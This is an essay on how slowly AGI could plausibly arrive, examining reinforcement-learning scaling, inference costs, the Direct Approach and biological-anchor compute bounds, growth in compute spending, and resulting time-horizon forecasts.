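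Scaling can be tested over a wider range of compute in games, because the models are small. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents on two single-player video games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so they also calculated Elo ratings by comparing agents on the same set of levels and counting the higher score as a win. The ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held when they extrapolated it by up to two orders of magnitude. When the ratings are converted to odds of winning, both trends are power laws with exponents of about 0.6. These exponents don't carry over to language models, because game agents start with no pre-training, but the study shows that returns to reinforcement learning need not be worse than a power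 law. Zheng and colleagues also found a stretch in one game where the usual pattern reversed, and they doubt that every task has a scaling law.

### Longer reasoning

New models usually combine more reinforcement learning with longer reasoning. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model scored only a little higher. Most of its gain came from its ability to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

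In the o1 chart, scores rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute. Sonnet 3.7 shows the same slope on AIME, as do several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. But Ord notes that some models and tests level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope.

Training a model is a one-time cost, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. By contrast, if a developer spends equal amounts on training and running its models, and every answer then takes 30 times as many tokens, its total compute rises about 15-fold. Gaining customers doesn't spread out this added cost, because each new customer uses the longer reasoning too.

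### Repeated attempts

Another way to spend inference compute is to have the model try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs 69 attempts to reach even odds of solving it. At 0.01%, it needs about 6,900. A benchmark mixes problems of many difficulties, so how quickly the solved share rises with more attempts depends on how many problems are very hard. If the share of problems with a success chance below p is proportional to p^b, the share still unsolved after N attempts falls roughly as a power law, N^(−b), when N is large. The exception is problems with no chance of success, which stay unsolved.

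Cheng and colleagues give an example from a reasoning task called BoxNet. The Qwen model solved 3.8% of the problems at the first attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If it had had a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. Its chance per attempt was therefore probably below one in a thousand on most of the problems. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model solved 9.9% at the first attempt and 51% within 1,024.

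BoxNet was an exception. On most tests, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the model's score when it had one attempt at each question but lowered it when it had 1,024. Training had made the model more likely to use methods that usually work and less likely to try others. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether such a method was new or just rare.

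If reinforcement learning mostly makes the methods a model already has more reliable, pre-training still limits what the model can eventually solve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this with small models that learned chess from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. More pre-training kept raising the share of problems they solved when given many attempts.

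Repeated attempts are useful only if a person or program can recognise the right answer. A program can do that for a formal proof or for code with good tests. For a business plan or a research design, choosing the best of a thousand attempts may be as hard as writing a good one.

### Do agents' costs grow faster than their time horizons?

METR's time horizons don't measure what a task costs. In one essay of his series, Ord asks how fast that cost is growing. If horizons and the cost per task both triple each year, an AI agent's cost stays the same multiple of a person's wage for the same work. Agents become cheaper relative to people if costs grow more slowly than horizons, and more expensive if costs grow faster. Ord suspects that costs may be growing faster, in which case part of METR's trend comes from increasingly heavy spending.

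Inference compute per task grew by a factor of up to 400 million over seven years. Dividing that by the growth in horizons shows that compute per hour of human work grew by a factor of at most about 100,000. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year, as *Meek Models* assumes, the cost per hour grew by a factor of at most about 10,000.

The true increase must be smaller, because this calculation leaves out large savings, such as using only part of a network for each token. The starting point was also extremely cheap, since GPT-2 could only do tasks that take a person a few seconds. Even a very large increase could therefore leave an agent cheaper than an engineer. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the actual cost of successful runs at each model's horizon with wages.

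### The falling price of a fixed ability

Epoch AI's main reply on costs is that Ord looks only at models that were the best available at release. The price of doing the same task drops quickly afterwards, because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them more efficiently, and because chips get cheaper.

On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, according to Epoch. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that costs overall fall "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

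Ord's and Epoch's figures are compatible because they measure different things. Ord's track what people pay when an ability first becomes available, which doesn't show how long that price will last. Epoch's track the price of a fixed ability over time, which shows how soon others can afford it but not what the next ability will cost. Both trends could continue at their current rates indefinitely, with each new ability starting out more expensive than the last and then getting cheap.

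Price series have other weaknesses as measures of efficiency. The price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises, if newer models use more tokens. Competition can also lower prices by cutting sellers' profits, without any technical improvement. Epoch is wary of its own earlier series for inference prices, which didn't account for reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to distortion from models that had seen the test questions. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the price of an ability that people can rely on may be falling by less than a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

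These rates determine how long high inference costs could delay the wide use of AGI. Suppose the first system able to do a job costs 100 times as much as a person. The system would match the person's cost after two years if its price fell tenfold a year, or just under three years if it fell fivefold. Those delays are small compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts. But if progress in algorithms stopped and only hardware got cheaper, at 1.4 times a year, the wait would be almost 14 years. A worst case with long timelines therefore also requires price declines to slow. Epoch suggests this could happen if models below a certain size can never work well as general agents.

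## Upper bounds on the compute needed for AGI

Slow returns to compute delay AGI only if AGI needs much more compute than developers already use. Nobody knows how much it needs, but a worst case requires only an amount that would surely be enough. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to estimate such an amount directly from the scaling law for prediction error, a method they call the Direct Approach. Their estimate is for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

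### From loss to undetectable text

The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If even an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be about as competent, because the judge would notice any serious flaw. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go superbly but in a recognisably inhuman way. Imitating people should therefore take at least as much compute as matching their competence.

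Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows what probability each of them would have given to every token, and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two. When the text is human, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the model's reducible loss per token. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches odds of R to 1 after about:

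tokens = ln R / reducible loss

For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, DeepMind's published constants give a reducible loss of:

406.4/(7×10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4×10^12)^0.28 = 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 0.247 nats

Since ln 100 is 4.6, an ideal judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 in about 19 tokens, or roughly one sentence.

To stay undetected for ten times as long, a model must cut its reducible loss to a tenth. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, that takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 10^6.5, times as much compute. The compute needed therefore grows as the 6.5th power of the length over which the model stays undetected.

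Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific writing as the task because cheap automated science would probably transform the economy. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an average paper is 5,600 tokens long. That is about 300 times the 19 tokens an ideal judge needs to tell Chinchilla's text from a human's, so matching human writing over a full paper would take about 10^16 times Chinchilla's training compute, or 10^40 FLOP. A leading model in 2025 used a little over 10^26 FLOP.

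In his blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* (2023), Barnett also named 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound, assuming 2022 algorithms. His central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35.

The compute estimate also depends on how confident the judge must be. Barnett and Besiroglu's chart uses 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. An ideal judge reaches that confidence in less than half as many tokens, so a model needs about 120 times as much compute to stay undetected over the same length.

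### Allowing for human judges

No person can do the ideal judge's calculation. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people reach the same conclusions as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant factor. A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as much text, so a model can fool that judge with 10^6.5 times less compute. An internal poll at Epoch put the median slowdown at 53, the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at about 290.

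The table applies these values to a 5,600-token paper at odds of 100 to 1. The last column uses the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

| Slowdown | Tokens needed to catch Chinchilla | FLOP for a paper, original constants | FLOP for a paper, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 19 | 10^40 | 10^37 |
| 10 | 190 | 10^33 | 10^31 |
| 53 | 1,000 | 10^29 | 10^27 |
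| 290 | 5,400 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

The last row can't be right, because it implies that Chinchilla, a model from 2022, could already write papers that pass for a scientist's. Barnett suggests estimating the slowdown from such failures. If Chinchilla can stay coherent for the length of a tweet but not a short blog post, the slowdown is at least 10 but below 50. A commenter on his post applied the same test to ChatGPT and estimated 25 to 75. Both estimates are based on impressions of what a model can do.

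Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would measure the slowdown directly and show whether it is constant. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubts that it is constant. He argues that people could correct for their slowness if they knew about it, and that they probably also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way.

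To get the full distribution, Barnett and Besiroglu combined their guess at the slowdown with a guess at the length of text required, which had a 15th percentile of 3,129 tokens and an 85th of 141,714. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80% of the resulting distribution spans about 18 orders of magnitude. Some of it fell below 10^25 FLOP. Developers had already reached that level without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu shifted the distribution upwards. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) ran their code and found a median of 10^36 FLOP with DeepMind's constants and 10^34 with the corrected ones.

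Epoch AI calls the result a "soft" upper bound. An upper bound would make forecast arrival dates too late, so Epoch's interactive model lowers the figures. It multiplies each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 10^39 FLOP becomes 10^35. Barnett made a similar adjustment in a comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, centring his own view on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

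These adjustments are reasonable for a forecast but not for a worst case. How slowly readers notice a paper's mistakes doesn't affect whether its findings are correct, so the cautious figure is 10^40, the estimate that assumes an ideal judge.

### The computation done by evolution

An older estimate uses a different method and gives similar amounts. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared the compute needed for transformative AI with several biological quantities. The largest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematodes, which are tiny but extremely numerous worms.

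Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so a developer who used as much computation and searched at least as well should be able to produce it too. Cotra's median estimate for this evolution anchor was about 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, falling to 10^36 by 2100 as algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10^45 FLOP.

The evolution anchor and the Direct Approach could each be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm either figure. The evolution anchor also counts only what happened inside nervous systems. It leaves out the bodies and surroundings that tested them, which a developer would have to simulate or replace. Intelligence may also have evolved by luck. Only a species that became intelligent can ask how intelligence arose, so one success on Earth doesn't show that the same amount of computation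 would usually be enough.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor only part of the weight in her forecast, whose median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI and come to think that automating most machine-learning research would be enough. She also thought it less likely that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been a reason to expect training to need a very large amount of compute. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt much too conservative.

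Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors have held up, and that the forecast date was too late mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch later estimated 200%. Nobody can check the anchors until AGI exists, but the error in the growth rate suggests that any bound based on a particular year's algorithms may become too high as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, a requirement of 10^40 FLOP falls to about 10^38 in four years.

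### Why the bound may be far too high

Current models can already do long tasks without being able to fool an ideal judge for that long. By the compute-only formula from *Meek Models*, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have a reducible loss of about 0.07 nats, and an ideal judge would detect it in about 66 tokens. Yet METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours.

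Many of the clues that let an ideal judge identify a model's writing have little to do with the quality of the work. They include slight differences in punctuation, word choice or how often an obscure name appears. Eliminating these differences takes enormous amounts of compute and may not improve the model's ability to do science.

The Direct Approach also leaves out most of what has improved models since 2024. Its loss formula describes a model that learns only by predicting text. It doesn't include reinforcement learning, which can make a model more likely to solve problems while making its writing less like a person's. It also doesn't include long reasoning or tools, which let a model test a program or check a calculation before it answers. Each of these could make a model competent at a much higher loss than the bound requires.

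### Running out of text

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the data objection as a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic assumes that training a model to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP. If developers divide the extra compute equally between parameters and data, as Chinchilla's rule recommends, the model would need about 100,000 times as much text as appears to exist. The sceptic expects only one-off gains from training on the same text several times, adding images and using more efficient algorithms.

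Under the Chinchilla formula, extra compute can't make up for this. With a fixed supply of D tokens, even an infinitely large model has a reducible loss of at least 410.7/D^0.28. Patel's figures imply a supply of about 6 trillion tokens, which puts this minimum at 0.109 nats. An ideal judge would then always catch the model within about 42 tokens, and a human with the median slowdown would do so within about 2,200. The corrected constants raise these figures to 104 and 5,500 tokens, but the ideal judge still needs only a fraction of a paper. So if the supply of text is fixed, no amount of compute satisfies the strict version of the bound.

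More text might not help with science either. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that developers may already train on every scientific paper they can get. If so, adding other text could lower the average loss without making the model better at science.

Patel's believer replies that models can produce their own training data. If a model solves a hard problem in one of a hundred attempts, developers can reward that success until the model solves such problems routinely, then move on to harder ones. The model only needs to be better at judging solutions than at writing them. The sceptic answers that reinforcement learning had so far only brought out abilities that models already had. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

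Reasoning models have since improved greatly through this kind of training, which favours the believer on the practical question, though it remains unclear how much of the gain was new ability. But this success doesn't make the bound valid. A model that learns from its own solutions isn't getting closer to the distribution of human text, so we can't use the Chinchilla formula to predict how much compute it needs. The shortage of text is therefore a stronger objection to the Direct Approach than to AGI itself.

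### Other ways the bound could fail

Even if text were unlimited, the calculation would still extrapolate a formula across 16 orders of magnitude. The corrected constants lower the ideal judge's requirement from 10^40 to 10^37 FLOP. But if reducible loss fell from Chinchilla's level with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small models, the requirement would be about 10^50 FLOP.

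The irreducible loss is also uncertain. To pass as human for a whole paper, a model has to come within 0.0008 nats of the true unpredictability of human text, but Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the irreducible loss has a standard error of about 0.03 nats, nearly 40 times as much. Another commenter on Barnett's post objected that the irreducible loss may be specific to one kind of model. Barnett replied that a sufficiently flexible model should approach the true value, but he accepted that real models might not, for example because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the lowest loss they could reach were 0.03 nats above the true value, an ideal judge would distinguish them from humans within about 150 tokens, however much compute they used.

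Compounding errors could also leave a model incompetent at the supposed bound. At the ideal judge's threshold, the reducible loss adds up to 4.6 nats over the paper. By the earlier calculation for tasks where every token must be right, the chance of success is e^(−4.6), or 1%. That is too pessimistic if most of the loss reflects harmless differences in style, or if the model can repair its mistakes, but we can't assume either when we need a guarantee. A 50% chance of success would require the total to fall to 0.69 nats, which takes about 10^45 FLOP. With the median human slowdown, the threshold allows 244 nats of loss per paper, so the lower figures in the table hold only if nearly all of that loss is harmless.

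A model can also do well on average but still make rare, serious errors. Sempere gives the example of a model whose output is nearly always indistinguishable from a person's but occasionally contains an obvious giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. One such error could invalidate the result of a research project.

A paper of 5,600 tokens may come from a year of work, including failed experiments and discarded ideas that never appear in it, so the relevant length could be much greater. Requiring ten times the length multiplies the compute needed by 10^6.5. When Convergence Analysis made that change in an earlier version of the interactive model, the median arrival date moved from 2033 to 2057.

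Science also requires observing the world. Commenters on Barnett's post argued that a model trained on existing papers might learn to rearrange known results but not to find new ones. Barnett answered that models already write original poetry, so they do more than copy their training text. But he agreed that science takes more than good reasoning, and said his method was mainly meant to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts. Even if the bound holds for that ability, it doesn't cover the experiments, equipment and practical skills a system would need to do a scientist's whole job.

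## What a compute slowdown does to the dates

Even if AGI needs far less than 10^40 FLOP, its arrival date depends on how fast developers can add compute. Training compute has grown quickly, partly because developers have trained for longer and taken a larger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue for long. A slowdown would also delay better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test them.

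### How fast compute is growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Epoch estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

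Longer training runs explain part of the difference. Since 2020, the time developers spend training a leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027 and sees economic reasons not to train for longer. If runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

The leading developers have also taken a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies kept growing that much faster than the world total, they would have about 80% of it within five years, and could then grow little faster than the industry. Their compute could keep growing fourfold a year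 after that only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Capital spending is still rising fast. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. But Amazon, Google and Meta now spend more than they take in. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $36 billion to minus $45 billion in a year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays figures from the *Financial Times*.

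LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. If that covers the same four companies, their spending would rise by about 60%. Epoch estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold each year, so the computing power they buy would grow about 2.4-fold, close to the current rate. Plans beyond 2027 are sparse. Oracle, another large builder of data centres, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to the Taiwanese news report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

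Electricity and construction limit how quickly companies can turn this money into working compute. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

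The largest single sites may also start to grow more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger site by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months. All of this makes fivefold annual growth hard to sustain, though it doesn't set a fixed ceiling on power.

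### Longer waits between investments

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would slow down even if investors remained willing to pay for it. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. How long they wait depends on the lead time, the time between planning a project and deploying the model. Epoch estimates that lead times grow with the size of the investment:

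| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

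Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly a year to the lead time. When Epoch made this argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch projects that longer lead times would push this to around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the date by less than two years. Epoch's delay is longer because the delays in its projection accumulate as compute grows.

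The size of the effect is a rough guess. Epoch also describes it as eight months per tenfold increase, and considers four months plausible. Builders can sometimes move much faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Investors might rely on benchmarks or early sales instead of waiting for a finished product. A developer can also keep its largest training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

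Investors have not waited so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, whereas Epoch's projection has spending growing 2.2-fold. Epoch's estimates of construction times have been more accurate, since gigawatt data centres take about two years to build. The argument may describe the early 2030s better than the present, because nobody has yet had to build new chip factories for a single developer.

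### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, expects money to become the limit on compute growth. By his estimates, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost rose 2.35-fold a year. A 2026 system costs roughly $25 billion. On the same trend, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks companies might pay for the 2028 system, but probably not the 2030 one unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

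If spending on the largest systems stops growing in 2028, their computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov puts at about 1.4-fold a year. Their computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050.

One critic instead estimated compute growth from the supply of chips. If production grows 1.3-fold a year and performance per chip 1.2-fold, available compute grows about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov agreed that this was plausible, which moves his date from 2050 to about 2045. Critics also noted that much of the current price is Nvidia's profit, which competition could reduce. Nesov replied that this might cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, saving less than three years.

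Even 1.4-fold growth a year might be too optimistic. Chips have become cheaper partly because the industry keeps spending more on research, and much of that money now comes from AI. If sales of AI chips stop growing, progress in chips could slow too. For now, Epoch's latest rate is higher, at 1.49-fold a year, and at that rate the second factor of 2,000 would take 19 years.

Nesov doesn't particularly expect this scenario. It requires that AI still isn't valuable enough to justify larger systems and that reinforcement learning fails to create broad new abilities. But he says he can't confidently rule it out, so it can serve as a worst case.

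### How compute growth sets horizon growth

To work out how a compute slowdown would affect time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used the power law they tested on the Llama and Qwen models. The horizon Y is proportional to (A·C)^γ, where A is the quality of algorithms and C is training compute.

Let g_Y be the growth rate of Y, meaning the rate at which its logarithm rises, and likewise for the other quantities. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives:

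g_Y = γ·(g_A + g_C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of research:

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments and k is a constant. λ measures how much more experimental compute helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

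g_A = k·E^λ / A^β

Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, the fraction rises and algorithms improve faster. If A^β grows faster, the fraction falls and their progress slows. The two therefore settle at the same growth rate, so β·g_A = λ·g_E, or:

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

At current rates of compute growth, half of any gap from this balance closes within months. If developers also keep training and experiments at fixed shares of their research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, g. Substituting into the first equation gives:

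g_Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g = c·g

The horizon's growth rate is therefore a constant, c, times the growth rate of compute. If compute grows at half the rate, the horizon does too, and its doubling time becomes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values give a c of about 0.89, so ten times the research compute would multiply the horizon by almost eight. Nearly half of that effect, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better algorithms. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, which implies a similar c of about 1. The forecasts use this historical ratio.

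The formula for algorithms leaves out the number of human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add it and let it keep growing as before, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so growth in researchers would offset only a small part of the slowdown's effect.

### The forecast dates

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Their projected compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

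If compute kept growing on its old trend, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability by 2029. With the slowdown, that date moves to 2033. The slowdown would delay one-week tasks at 50% reliability by about two years, and one-month tasks at 80% reliability by about seven years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

Higher reliability means a longer delay because of when the growth has to happen. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it is further from one month when the slowdown begins. More of its remaining growth then takes place at the slower rate. The delay, if the slowdown is sudden, is:

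delay = doublings still needed × increase in doubling time

If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling takes seven months longer. In METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. Reaching the same task length at 80% rather than 50% reliability would therefore add about 17 months to the delay. This holds even if the two horizons grow at the same rate, and METR finds that they have followed very similar trends.

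Weaker returns to compute also lengthen the delay. Whitfill and colleagues' data weakly suggest that the exponent falls as compute grows. If it does, the delay for one-week tasks in their model rises from two years to seven, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last and the developer has to gather most of that compute after growth has slowed.

### Spending and horizons since the forecast

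OpenAI's later plans broadly match the spending path behind these forecasts. Brockman's figure of $50 billion in spending for 2026 and the expected increase in power by 2027 imply that growth will stay fast for now and any serious slowdown will come later. But these figures include compute for serving customers, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out. If serving customers takes up a growing share of the chips, growth in research compute could slow before growth in total compute does.

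Horizons have grown faster than the old trend of one doubling every seven months. METR's page of estimates lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, while its April 2026 chart put it at about three hours. On the old trend, either figure would have reached 16 hours only in early 2027, but METR added a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours to its chart in May 2026. This lead reduces the expected delay, because fewer doublings will remain when compute growth slows.

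It also gives reason to doubt that c is constant. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months, the figure Newsroom America gives, which means eightfold growth a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If its research compute grew at the same rate, c would be about 1.5. Early gains from reinforcement learning that took little compute could have raised c temporarily. It would then fall as those gains ran out, at the same time as compute growth slowed.

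The older trend may also be an unreliable guide because of how task difficulty rises with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose at a nearly steady rate, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizons of models such as o1 grew through this easy range in 2023 and 2024, so the historical ratio may overstate how much compute helps on longer tasks. The fast growth since then is harder to dismiss, because it came mostly on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

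### A worst-case table

The dates below are original arithmetic, not a published forecast. They start from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, and show how long it takes to reach a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours. These are about 10 and 125 times as long as the starting horizon. If compute grows by a factor of r each year, then:

years = ln(target / 16) / (c·ln r)

Growth of 3.3-fold a year matches the recent increase in the world's AI chip capacity. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so compute could double each year if spending grew by about a third annually. Growth of 1.4-fold a year is Nesov's case, in which spending stops growing. With c = 1, the horizon grows in proportion to compute, while c = 0.5 means weaker returns.

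| Compute growth per year | Work-month, c = 1 | Work-year, c = 1 | Work-month, c = 0.5 | Work-year, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 2.0 years (2028) | 4.0 years (2030) | 3.9 years (2030) | 8.1 years (2034) |
| 2 times | 3.4 years (2029) | 7.0 years (2033) | 6.8 years (2033) | 13.9 years (2040) |
| 1.4 times | 7.0 years (2033) | 14.3 years (2040) | 13.9 years (2040) | 28.7 years (2055) |

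The right-hand columns are close to what would happen if algorithms stopped improving. Only training compute would then raise the horizon, so c would equal γ, or 0.454. At 1.4-fold growth, the horizon would take about 15 years to reach a work-month and about 32 to reach a work-year.

The bottom row is deliberately harsh because it assumes that compute growth had already collapsed in May 2026. If compute instead grows 3.3-fold a year through 2028 and 1.4-fold a year after that, then with c = 1 the horizon passes a work-month before the slowdown and reaches a work-year around the start of 2034.

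Even if spending stopped growing, compute growth would fall only gradually toward 1.4-fold a year. Lu explains that further progress on a fixed budget depends on how quickly efficiency doubles, but developers also keep the chips they already own. Suppose total compute has just tripled in a year, so that new chips provide two-thirds of it. If spending then stays flat, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year and no chips wear out, total compute still grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. With c = 1, this slower decline brings the work-month forward from 7.0 years to 4.8, and the work-year from 14.3 to 11.9.

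A falling exponent could delay these dates more than slow growth in compute. Suppose the exponent, c, starts at 1 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The horizon could then grow at most about 28-fold, to roughly 440 hours. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, the horizon would take 12 years to reach a work-month, and it would never reach a work-year. Whitfill and colleagues' data can't rule this out.

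The starting horizon is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI can manage only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predicted.

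A lower starting point adds the same number of years to every target. The next table shows the extra time when c = 1, and that time doubles when c = 0.5. The tenfold gap for real work is an assumed figure, used for illustration.

| Reason for a lower start | 3.3 times a year | 2 times a year | 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times too long (horizon 2.3 times shorter) | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
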